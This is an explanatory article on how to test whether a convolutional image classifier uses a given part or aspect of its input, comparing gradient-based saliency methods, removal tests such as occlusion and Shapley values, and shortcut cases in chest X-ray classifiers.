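# What It Means for a Convolutional Network to Use Part of Its Input, and How to Test It

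## What it could mean for a network to use part of an image

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Its most familiar use is image classification, which assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "car wheel". *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) traces the present effort to explain such networks to 2012, when one called AlexNet won the ImageNet photo-labelling contest by a wide margin. A trained network consists of millions of adjusted numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why a given photograph got its label. So researchers run tests and report the results in sentences like "the network uses texture". Such sentences have no single agreed meaning, and one experiment can support a sentence that another refutes.

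Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat on a sofa, and someone claims that the network recognises this cat by its fur. One way to test the claim is to alter the fur slightly, by darkening a few hairs or shifting a stripe, and measure the change in the network's score for "cat". If the score changes a lot, the output has high sensitivity to the fur. A more drastic test is to remove the fur, for example by painting the cat's body flat grey inside its outline. If the score falls sharply, the network shows reliance on the fur. A third test is to search for other images that produce the same response. If all of them contain cat fur, the response preserves the fur. If some show a smooth plastic cat, or something no person would call a cat, the network can give that response without fur.

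"Use" can mean sensitivity, reliance or preservation, and each can be defined in more than one way. Reliance, for instance, could require a change in the label or only in the score. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) count a visual cue as evidence for a class if removing it lowers the score of that class, and they keep only cues whose effect exceeds a set threshold. The network can rely on the fur by this definition even if it still labels the grey-painted cat a cat.

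### What the network computes

A computer stores a grey photograph as a grid of numbers, which in the usual 8-bit format run from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour photograph has three such grids, called channels, for red, green and blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, such an image has 150,528 numbers, which can be written as a single list x.

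A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. A 3×3 kernel with negative weights in its left column and matching positive ones in its right gives a large result where the image changes from dark to light, left to right, and zero where the brightness is even. The results form a new grid, and the next step, ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces every negative number in it with zero. Without this step or something like it, any stack of convolutions would amount to a single weighted sum. A network repeats these operations in layers, often shrinking the grids, so that a number in a late layer depends on a large patch of the image.

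The network ends by computing logits, one raw score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities: P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), where S_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred logits because the probability of a class can rise when only the scores of other classes fall. Suppose "cat" and "dog" both have a logit of 5 and the other logits are low enough to ignore. The probability of "cat" is then 50%. If a change to the fur lowers the "dog" logit to 3, the probability of "cat" rises to 88% although its own logit has not changed. Whether the "cat" score is sensitive to the fur therefore depends on whether the score is the logit or the probability.

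In a model that is just a weighted sum, S_c = w·x + b, the weights w are how much each pixel counts, and they are the same for every photograph. A convolutional network has no such fixed weights, but Simonyan and colleagues approximate it by a weighted sum that holds only close to one photograph x₀. Here w is the gradient of the logit at x₀, and each entry is the rate at which the logit changes with one number in the image.

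The three meanings of "use" can lead to different conclusions, as a made-up example shows. Let t be the amount of fur-like texture in a photograph, and let the "cat" logit depend on it as ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 4). The logit rises from 0 to 4 as t goes from 0 to 4, then stays at 4. For a very furry cat with t = 8, a slight change to the texture doesn't change the logit, so sensitivity is zero. Removing all the texture takes the logit from 4 to 0, so reliance is total. Every image with t of 4 or more gets the same logit, so the response preserves the information that there is a lot of texture, but not how much.

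Gradients also explain a weakness of these networks. If the entries of w average only 0.0001 in absolute value, then changing each of the 150,528 numbers by one grey level, in whichever direction lowers the logit, lowers it by about 15, as far as the linear approximation can be trusted. A person would see no difference. An adversarial example is an image with a small perturbation like this, chosen to change the network's answer. In adversarial training, every training step includes a search for the worst small perturbation of each image within a fixed limit, and the network is adjusted to give the original label anyway. An adversarially trained network resists such perturbations much better than an ordinary one, though not perfectly.

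### Pixels, regions and aspects

Bau points out that an image network takes in pixels, which mean little on their own, whereas a simpler medical model may take in variables such as age or heart rate. The interesting claims about what an image network uses are therefore about properties such as fur, rather than individual pixels. "Fur" could mean either the region of the photograph that the cat's coat fills or a texture that a patterned cushion could also have. An input aspect is any property of an image that a network might use. Some aspects, such as a pixel or a region, have a place in the image. Others, such as brightness, colour, texture, shape and the balance of fine and coarse detail, can be spread over all of it.

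Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023), in *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, built a task around an aspect of the second sort. Each image shows one evenly grey circle among small noise squares, and the class depends on the circle's brightness. The task deliberately puts brightnesses from 0 to 30, from 120 to 150 and from 210 to 240 in the same class, so knowing only that a circle is darker or lighter doesn't help to classify it. A network with four convolutional layers and a final layer with three logits classified 98.2% of new images correctly, against a base rate of 35.3%.

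They then shuffled the pixels, which scatters the circle over the whole image and destroys its outline. A network of the same design, trained on the shuffled images, still reached 97.6%. A much smaller design reached only 84.5% on shuffled images, compared with 91.7% on intact ones. Shuffling leaves no region to point at but preserves the brightness that determines the class. On the intact images, a map of important pixels could correctly mark the inside of the circle without showing whether the circle's brightness, size or position determined the network's answer.

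### Necessary and sufficient inputs

Painting over the fur tests whether the fur is necessary. Hiding everything except the fur tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can easily give opposite results. If a network returns "cat" whenever it gets either the ears or the fur, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. If it returns "cat" only when it gets both, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

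Several papers define sufficiency precisely. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classification when a mask covers all the others, meaning that no smaller subset would do so. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) instead requires the probability of the class to stay above a chosen threshold, and fills the hidden pixels with the average value over all images. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) works with small patches, blurs the rest of the image, and requires at least 90% of the original score. In these tests the filler, or baseline, represents missing pixels, and Bau calls the choice of it arbitrary. A patch of fur might be sufficient when the sofa around it is blurred but not when the sofa is replaced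 with grey.

The part-based work also reports, from earlier research, that a single photograph often has several minimal sufficient sets. This complicates the search for a single part that the network uses. If two of the sets share no pixels, the network can still give the same answer when either one is hidden, so a search for necessary pixels finds none. In a real network, however, the newly visible surroundings may interfere and change the answer. Some researchers therefore look for sets that are both sufficient and necessary. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the term "complete explanation" for a minimal set of this kind.

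Finding any of these sets is hard. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) notes that the exact search is NP-hard, so in practice no known method stays fast as the number of pixels grows, and researchers solve easier versions of the problem. In the original procedure behind the overinterpretation work, the number of network runs grows with the square of the number of inputs, reaching on the order of 2.5 billion for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. The work's faster variant uses the gradient to choose which pixels to mask and masks many at a time. The set it returns is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

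### One image and many

The claim that a network recognises the cat in one photograph by its fur is different from the claim that it recognises cats in general by their fur, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Bau lists this among the drawbacks of occlusion, the method of covering parts of a photograph in turn, because the results don't generalise beyond that photograph. Simonyan and colleagues worked at both levels. They computed gradients for single photographs. To study a class, they started from a blank image and adjusted it step by step to raise the class's logit, with a penalty on extreme pixel values, which produced an image that wasn't based on any particular photograph.

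Another approach is to combine many single-image results. Spectral relevance analysis, which *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes, sorts a large number of heatmaps into clusters to reveal patterns shared by groups of images. Most commonly, though, researchers remove an aspect from every test image and report the change in accuracy, an average that doesn't show how the effect varies between images. If accuracy falls by ten points when all textures are blurred, the network may have switched to a wrong answer on one image in ten while its scores on the rest barely changed, or its scores for the correct answer may have fallen on every image but changed the answer only in close cases.

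### A pneumonia classifier that depended on the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

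The high AUC came partly from differences between the hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUC dropped to 0.805 and 0.733.

To check this suspicion, they assembled training sets of equal size that differed only in how pneumonia was split between the hospitals. When 5% of the images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using information about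 which hospital an image came from.

Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the image, and its appearance differs between hospitals. A separate network trained to identify the hospital responded strongly to the token. But of the 49 subregions in each NIH X-ray, an average of 35.7 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The token is therefore nearly sufficient for identifying the hospital but far from necessary. Someone who painted over it and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the hospital.

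DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, went further with a COVID-19 classifier that lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. They took one X-ray with the disease and one without, and swapped the markers that show which side of the body is which. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the healthy patient's X-ray, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the other. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four produced a larger rise and none a larger fall. The markers almost certainly changed the output for this pair of images, but the test doesn't show how often they do so across thousands of patients, or what would happen if a hospital cropped them out. Going by the 35.7 subregions in the pneumonia study, cropping may well leave the classifier with plenty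 of other signs of where the X-ray came from.

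## Use as sensitivity to small changes

There are good reasons to say that a network uses whatever its score is sensitive to. The gradient describes the network itself at the original photograph. It needs no baseline, whereas a removal test measures the network's response to an altered image. The gradient also takes little compute. Backpropagation works back from the logit through the layers, computing how fast the logit would change with each number in each layer, and a single pass gives the rates for every number in the image. Nudging those numbers one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each. Anyone can check the result by changing the image slightly, running the network again and seeing whether the logit moved by the predicted amount.

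Simonyan and colleagues displayed the gradient as an image called a saliency map. For each pixel, they computed the gradient of the class logit with respect to the red, green and blue values, took the absolute values and kept the largest. The brightest pixels in the map are those where a small change affects the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, which asks for a box around each object. Their network was trained only on image labels, without boxes, and its error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. This result didn't come from the maps alone. Because a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, they used a colour-based procedure to extend the marked area to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The result suggests that gradients tend to be large on the object, but it doesn't show which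 property of the object makes them large.

### From pixels to aspects

A saliency map has one number per pixel, whereas claims like "the network uses brightness" concern aspects. To measure sensitivity to an aspect, write a small change in it as a list p, with one entry for every number in the image. For brightness, every entry of p is 1. For redness, the entries are 1 in the red channel and 0 in the other two. The rate at which the logit S changes as the image moves in the direction p is

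D_p S = ∇S · p = Σ_i (∂S/∂x_i) p_i.

The calculation multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of p and adds up the products. Once the gradient is available, it requires no further run of the network.

A two-pixel edge detector, f = x₁ − x₂, shows why the distinction matters. Its gradient is (1, −1), so both pixels have the same value, 1, in the saliency map. Suppose the pixels are 120 and 100, which gives f = 20. Brightening both by 10 leaves f at 20, and the derivative along p = (1, 1) is 1 − 1 = 0. Raising the left pixel by 10 and lowering the right one by 10 increases f to 40, and the derivative along p = (1, −1) is 1 + 1 = 2. The detector is sensitive to each pixel and to the contrast between them, but not to the same brightness change in both.

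The function f = x₁ + x₂ measures only brightness, but its saliency map is identical to the edge detector's because the map drops the signs. So even a perfectly accurate saliency map can't show whether a network is sensitive to brightness. The signed gradient can, but only after someone has chosen p.

That choice takes some thought. If "brighter" means 10% more light rather than 10 more grey levels, the two pixels become 132 and 110, and the edge detector's output rises from 20 to 22. A change in texture is harder to define. One option is to let p be the difference between the photograph and a slightly blurred copy, but blurring also softens outlines. The size of p matters too, since doubling every entry doubles the derivative. To claim that a network is more sensitive to texture than to colour, a researcher needs a common scale for the two changes, such as how visible they are to a person.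 The gradient view needs no baseline, but the researcher must still decide what counts as a change in an aspect.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Several well-known methods modify the gradient. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the corresponding pixel. This is meant to turn a rate into an amount, since in a weighted sum w_i x_i is exactly what pixel i adds to the score. For the edge detector at (120, 100), the products are 120 and −100, which add up to the output of 20. The sum of the products is also the derivative along p = x, the rate at which the score changes as the whole image gets proportionally brighter. A drawback is that a pixel with the value zero gets zero importance, whatever its gradient. The method thus treats zero as "absent", so it relies on a baseline, which the plain gradient does not.

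Sundararajan, Taly and Yan made the baseline explicit in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients. Choose a baseline image x′, often all black, and fade it into the photograph x along a straight line. Compute the gradient at each step, average, and multiply by the total change in each pixel:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a few dozen steps, which takes a few dozen backward passes instead of one. The method averages gradients along the path because the gradient can be zero at the photograph even though the score rose a lot on the way there, a problem known as saturation. The invented cat classifier described earlier, with the logit ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 4) for an amount t of fur texture, is saturated at t = 8.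 Starting from t = 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is ½ and the attribution is ½ × 8 = 4, the whole logit.

The attribution equals the whole logit because adding up the rate of change along a path gives the total change. The attributions therefore always sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. The argument for the method is based on a list of axioms that includes completeness. Others require that a pixel the function doesn't depend on gets zero, that two networks computing the same function get the same map (implementation invariance), that the map of a weighted sum of two networks is the weighted sum of their maps (linearity), and that interchangeable pixels with equal values get equal attributions (symmetry).

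These axioms don't determine a single answer. Any other path from x′ to x also satisfies all of them except possibly symmetry, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes. The straight line is the only single path that always respects symmetry, but *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) points out that some averages over several paths also respect it. For example, two methods that meet every axiom on the list give different answers for f = x₁²x₂ at the point (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). The straight line gives x₁ two thirds of the credit and x₂ one third. Raising one input fully and then the other, and averaging over the two orders, gives each of them half.

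Researchers are still proposing new paths. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the straight line brings in outlines and fine detail at the same rate, and so collects erratic gradients from the detail early on. Their path brings in the coarse structure first. They report cleaner maps, but concede that their justification for the path doesn't guarantee a more faithful map, and that the straight line has no such guarantee either. Whichever path is used, integrated gradients divide up the difference between the photograph and a black image. This makes them close to a removal test, rather than a measure of sensitivity at the photograph.

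### SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Raw saliency maps usually look speckled. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov and colleagues proposed adding different random noise to many copies of the photograph, computing a map for each copy and averaging the maps. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that their sharpest maps came from noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel. On a photograph that spans all 256 grey levels, that is between 25 and 51 levels, which a person can easily see.

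The usual rationale for averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image is that a ReLU network's gradient changes abruptly between nearly identical images, so its value at a single point is partly accidental. Averaging removes these abrupt changes, but the average gradient over noisy copies equals the gradient of the average score over those copies, so SmoothGrad gives the sensitivity of a smoothed network rather than the deployed one. This loses information if the speckle in the raw gradient map reflects real features of the model. *SmoothGrad* allows that the sharpening may have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the speckle reflects such features or a limitation of the method. Adversarial examples suggest that at least some of the speckle is real, since an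 attacker who follows the raw gradient does change the network's answer. If so, smoothing removes part of what the map should show on a strict reading of sensitivity.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares its rule at each ReLU with two others. Ordinary backpropagation passes the signal back only if the ReLU's input was positive when the network processed the photograph. An older method, the deconvolutional network, ignores that input and passes the signal back only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both to be positive. This produces a clean picture of the parts that push the score up, but Wang and colleagues note that it removes evidence against the class.

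A further problem with guided backpropagation is that its result is not a derivative of the score and depends on how the function is written. For example, the edge detector can be written as f = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), which gives the same output as before because pixel values are never negative. The signal that reaches the right-hand ReLU is −1, so guided backpropagation blocks it and returns (1, 0) instead of (1, −1). The sensitivity to brightness computed from this map is 1, but the true value is 0.

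Grad-CAM uses the true derivative but takes it with respect to a late convolutional layer instead of the input pixels. This layer holds a stack of small grids A^k, each responding to some pattern. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every number in these grids and averages it over each grid to get one weight α_k. It then forms the weighted sum of the grids and sets negative values to zero, giving ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k), and stretches the result to the size of the photograph. It builds on the finding that the late layers of a classifier locate objects fairly well, even when the training labels contain no locations. An earlier version, class activation mapping, worked only for networks with a particular final layer, and computing the weights from gradients removed that restriction.

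The drawback is low resolution. ResNet-18, a common network, shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32, so a 64 by 64 image becomes a grid of four cells.

### Sensitivity over a whole dataset

All these maps describe one photograph at a time. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, combines the gradients from many. For each of n images, take the gradient g as a column of numbers, multiply every entry by every other entry to form a square table, and average the tables:

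M = (1/n) Σ g gᵀ.

The diagonal of M holds the average squared gradient for each pixel. The other entries hold the average product of the gradients for each pair of pixels, and they make M useful for aspects. For any direction p, pᵀMp is the average, over the dataset, of the squared derivative along p. For the edge detector, M has 1s on the diagonal and −1s off it. This gives 0 for p = (1, 1) and 4 for p = (1, −1), so M separates brightness from contrast. The diagonal alone can't separate them, because it is (1, 1) for both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂.

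The AGOP comes from the theory of how networks learn, which links it to the weights that training produces in each layer. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, May 2026) tested it as a way to explain image classifiers, using only the diagonal. This restriction is understandable, because the full matrix for a 224 by 224 colour image would have almost 23 billion entries. However, averaging the squared derivative along one chosen p doesn't require the matrix.

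Most of the tests used 8 by 8 images in which four pixels form a T or an L, and this shape determines the class. Katakam scored each map by its overlap with those four pixels, where 1 is perfect and a random map gets about 0.06. When the shape stayed in one place and added to the brightness, the gradient weighted by the diagonal scored 0.314, integrated gradients 0.218 and the plain gradient 0.201. When the shape multiplied a random background, the diagonal by itself scored 0.337, and integrated gradients fell to 0.048, slightly worse than chance. When the shape moved and rotated, integrated gradients scored 0.540 and the diagonal only 0.080, because the diagonal is a dataset average and is of little help if the relevant pixels differ from image to image. In a fourth task, where the class depended on a combination of pixels with no separate effects, every method failed. Some scores for that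 task are negative, which an ordinary overlap ratio can't be, so those results need caution.

Katakam also reports that the findings carry over to rendered 3D scenes, in which a ResNet-18 had to tell whether metal or rubber objects predominated. The weighted gradient scored 0.129 and the diagonal 0.149, both above integrated gradients at 0.109, but a random map scored 0.130 and SmoothGrad did best with 0.179. The highest point of the diagonal fell on a relevant object in none of the 500 images, although such objects covered about 16% of the pixels. So far, the AGOP looks more promising as a way to measure sensitivity to a chosen aspect across a dataset, which Katakam didn't try, than as another heatmap.

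### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

Researchers often judged saliency methods by how convincing their maps looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter criterion in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning.

The weight test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working towards the input. After each stage, it recomputed the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps barely changed, even when no trained weights were left. In the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible through many stages and the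 ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar, but the signs became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random.

The label test compares networks trained on the true labels with networks trained on shuffled labels. A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise, and it reached over 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM again gave different maps for the two kinds of network. Guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of each handwritten digit, although the network trained on shuffled labels had not learned to recognise digits.

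Adebayo and colleagues explain the surviving outlines in two ways. First, methods that multiply the gradient by the input reproduce the input. Where a digit's background is zero, the product is zero whatever the gradient. Second, convolution by itself emphasises edges. In a network with a single 3×3 filter, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. That pattern, and therefore the derivative, is constant across an even area and changes at an edge. A network that has learned nothing can therefore produce an edge-like map.

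Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the images made the test unfair. When a picture contains only a handwritten digit on an empty background, even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, and the correct maps for the trained and random networks would then look alike. They built tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, a network had to tell whether the lower half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. In a third, two photographs sat side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the one from a fixed group of classes. On all of these, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the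 tasks with two objects they marked the one that mattered. The evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) reply that the weight test conflicts with a test that alters the image. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the score fell. Guided backpropagation, which does badly in the weight test, clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They trace the conflict partly to the weight test's similarity measure, under which two maps of unrelated noise count as maximally different. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect result, and noisy gradients benefit from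 the same flaw. They also show that random weights near the output leave much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. The lower layers still respond strongly to the same places, and in a ResNet, where skip connections carry signals past each layer, the logits before and after randomising one layer remain strongly correlated. Binder and colleagues accept the weight test as a yes-or-no check for any effect of the weights, but reject it as a way to rank methods.

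Both replies seem right, but they support guided backpropagation less than they might appear to. The blurring test measures reliance, and a method can be good at finding regions whose removal matters while getting the derivatives wrong, as guided backpropagation does for the two-pixel edge detector. Most ImageNet photographs, like the digits, have one main object near the centre. On such a photograph, a guided backpropagation map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so the map is weak evidence about that network.

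### Which score to differentiate

The plain gradient passes these tests and needs neither a baseline nor a path. But Sarpong and Commey (2026) maintain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and the gradient does depend on an easily overlooked choice of which score to differentiate. Most of these methods use the logit.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that a network's logit gradients can change arbitrarily while its output probabilities stay the same. Adding any function g(x) of the image x to every logit multiplies each term in the softmax formula by exp(g(x)). This common factor cancels, so the probabilities are unchanged for every possible image, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g.

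A two-class version of the edge detector has logits S_A = x₁ − x₂ and S_B = x₂ − x₁. Its probabilities depend only on the difference S_A − S_B = 2(x₁ − x₂), so brightness has no effect on them. Adding g = 5(x₁ + x₂) to both logits changes the gradient of S_A from (1, −1) to (6, 4), and its derivative along brightness from 0 to 10. The altered classifier's logit is now very sensitive to brightness and the original's is not sensitive at all, even though the two classifiers give identical probabilities for every image. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies the same trick to VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the picture showed, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

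Nobody deliberately adds such a function to an ordinary network, and the logit gradients do tend to fall on the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation based on reading exp(S_c(x)) as a measure of how plausible the image x is as a member of class c. On this reading, the gradient of the logit points towards more typical members of the class. If training happens to make this implicit measure resemble the real distribution of images, the gradients will look sensible. But they will then reflect what is typical of cats, which may differ from what the network uses to tell cats from dogs.

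They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training some networks to match the distribution of images better and another to match it worse. To score the maps, they replaced the pixels marked as least important with the image's average value and measured how well accuracy held up. It held up best with maps from the better-matched networks and worst with maps from the worse-matched one. They also used all the maps to choose pixels for the same ordinary network. Surprisingly, the better-matched networks' gradients found its unimportant pixels more reliably than its own gradients did. This counts against preferring the gradient on the grounds that it examines the actual network, although this comparison, too, measures reliance and not sensitivity.

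Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. One alternative is the gradient of the log-probability, ∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k, in which g cancels. But the probability of "cat" can change because of the "dog" score alone, which is why Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits. The log-probability gradient also shrinks towards zero when the network is very confident. The gradient of the difference between two logits avoids both the arbitrary g and the shrinking, and it shows more specifically which small changes favour "cat" over "dog". There is no standard choice in practice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that logits gave better localisation for gradient and integration methods, while methods of the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities.

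Changing the score doesn't remove every difficulty. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss, which is minus the log-probability of a given class. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but each entry of its gradient can change by as much as 10. Unlike the function g, the ripple affects the probabilities, so the gradient is correct. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a full wave is about a sixth as wide as one grey level, so the gradient would poorly predict the effect of any change that an ordinary image file can store.

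## Use as loss when something is removed

Painting over the cat's fur and running the network again is an example of ablation. The best argument for ablation is that it is an experiment, which changes one thing, leaves the rest of the photograph alone and measures the result. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the reasoning to Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except in one circumstance. Ablation needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so an outsider can apply it to a commercial system whose weights are secret. It also works both for a region, such as one corner of the photograph, and for an aspect of the whole image, such as colour, which can be removed by turning the photograph grey.

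The reliance of a score f on a part or aspect S of an image x is

R_S(x) = f(x) − f(x with S removed).

A positive R_S means S supported the class, and a negative R_S means S counted against it. Averaging R_S over many photographs gives a figure for a whole dataset. Unlike the gradient, R_S detects the use of an aspect even when the score has stopped responding to small changes in it, as with the texture of the very furry cat in the earlier example. However, R_S depends on the baseline that replaces S.

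### Occlusion with a sliding patch

Zeiler and Fergus published the best-known version of this test, occlusion, in 2014. Polzounov, Terpugova and colleagues (2016), in *Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks*, applied it to a network that identifies individual whales. They recorded the probability of the correct whale for the intact photograph, then blacked out a small square, ran the network again and took the drop in probability as that square's importance. Repeating this with other squares produced a heatmap.

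Biologists recognise right whales by the pale markings on their heads. Polzounov and colleagues expected their heatmaps to highlight those markings, but the heatmaps also gave high scores to waves and splashes. The network classified about 80% of its training photographs correctly but only 15% of new ones, where guessing among the 38 whales would give 2.6%. If it memorised the training photographs, it may well have memorised the water in them too. The evidence is a few example heatmaps, but they revealed a problem that one could not locate from the accuracy figures alone.

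A smaller square gives a finer map but removes less of the image. A small black patch on a cat's flank, for example, leaves most of the coat in view. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64 by 64 square that moved 8 pixels at a time across images of 224 by 224, which takes 441 runs per image if the square never crosses the edge.

Redundancy causes a more serious problem. If either the ears or the fur is enough for the network to output "cat", covering just one of them doesn't change the output. Occlusion therefore gives both a score of zero, although the network uses nothing else. Covering an X-ray piece by piece could likewise miss the pneumonia classifier's dependence on the hospital if several regions each reveal which hospital it was.

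### The Shapley value

One remedy is to test each input in different company. Let u(A) be the score when only the inputs in A are visible. For the network that accepts either ears or fur, let u be 0 with neither visible and 4 with the ears, the fur or both. If the ears appear first, they raise the score from 0 to 4. If they appear after the fur, they add nothing. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

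φ_ears = ½[u(ears) − u(nothing)] + ½[u(ears and fur) − u(fur)] = ½(4 − 0) + ½(4 − 4) = 2.

The fur also gets 2, and together they account for the full logit of 4. With d inputs, the general formula is

φ_i = (1/d) Σ_A [u(A with i) − u(A)] / C(d − 1, |A|),

where the sum runs over every set A that leaves out input i, |A| is the number of inputs in A, and C(d − 1, |A|) is the number of sets of that size.

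The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Covert and colleagues list its properties, which include counterparts of four axioms for integrated gradients: completeness, symmetry, linearity and zero credit for an input that has no effect. Only the Shapley value has all the listed properties here, because u treats each input as either visible or hidden, with no path between the two. Covert and colleagues consider it the most complete of the summaries they compare.

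The Shapley value corrects the misleading zeros by averaging, but it doesn't show whether the inputs are substitutes or are needed together. Suppose a second network needs both the ears and the fur, so that u is 4 with both and 0 otherwise. Then φ_ears is ½(0 − 0) + ½(4 − 0), which is again 2. The two networks have identical Shapley values, even though removing the ears leaves u at 4 in the first and lowers it to 0 in the second.

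The values also depend on how the researcher divides the image. If the researcher splits the fur into two regions, each still sufficient by itself, the three regions get 4/3 each, and the fur's total rises from 2 to 8/3. A related measure, the Banzhaf value, gives every set A the same weight, and the fur's total stays at 2 after this split. But the three Banzhaf values sum to 3, so they no longer add up to the whole score of 4.

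Computing the Shapley value exactly for an arbitrary network requires running the network on every subset of regions. A 7 by 7 grid of regions has 2⁴⁹ subsets, about 563 trillion, so researchers estimate the value from a sample.

### Three choices in every removal test

Covert and colleagues found 26 methods that work by removal and described each by how it removes an input, which output it measures and how it summarises the results. Six of them illustrate how much these choices vary.

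| Method | How it removes | Output it watches | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Black | Class score, one image | Drop when one region goes |
| RISE | Black | Class score, one image | Average score when a pixel is visible |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other examples | Class score, one image | Shapley value |
| Meaningful Perturbations | Blur | Class score, one image | Small set whose removal gives a low score |
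| Extremal Perturbations | Blur | Class score, one image | Set of fixed size that alone gives a high score |
| Permutation test | Values from other examples | Error over a dataset | Rise in error when one input goes |

The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. This makes disagreements between methods easier to trace. Occlusion and RISE, for example, differ only in how they summarise. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible. The average for a pixel in the ears therefore includes results from masks that hide the fur.

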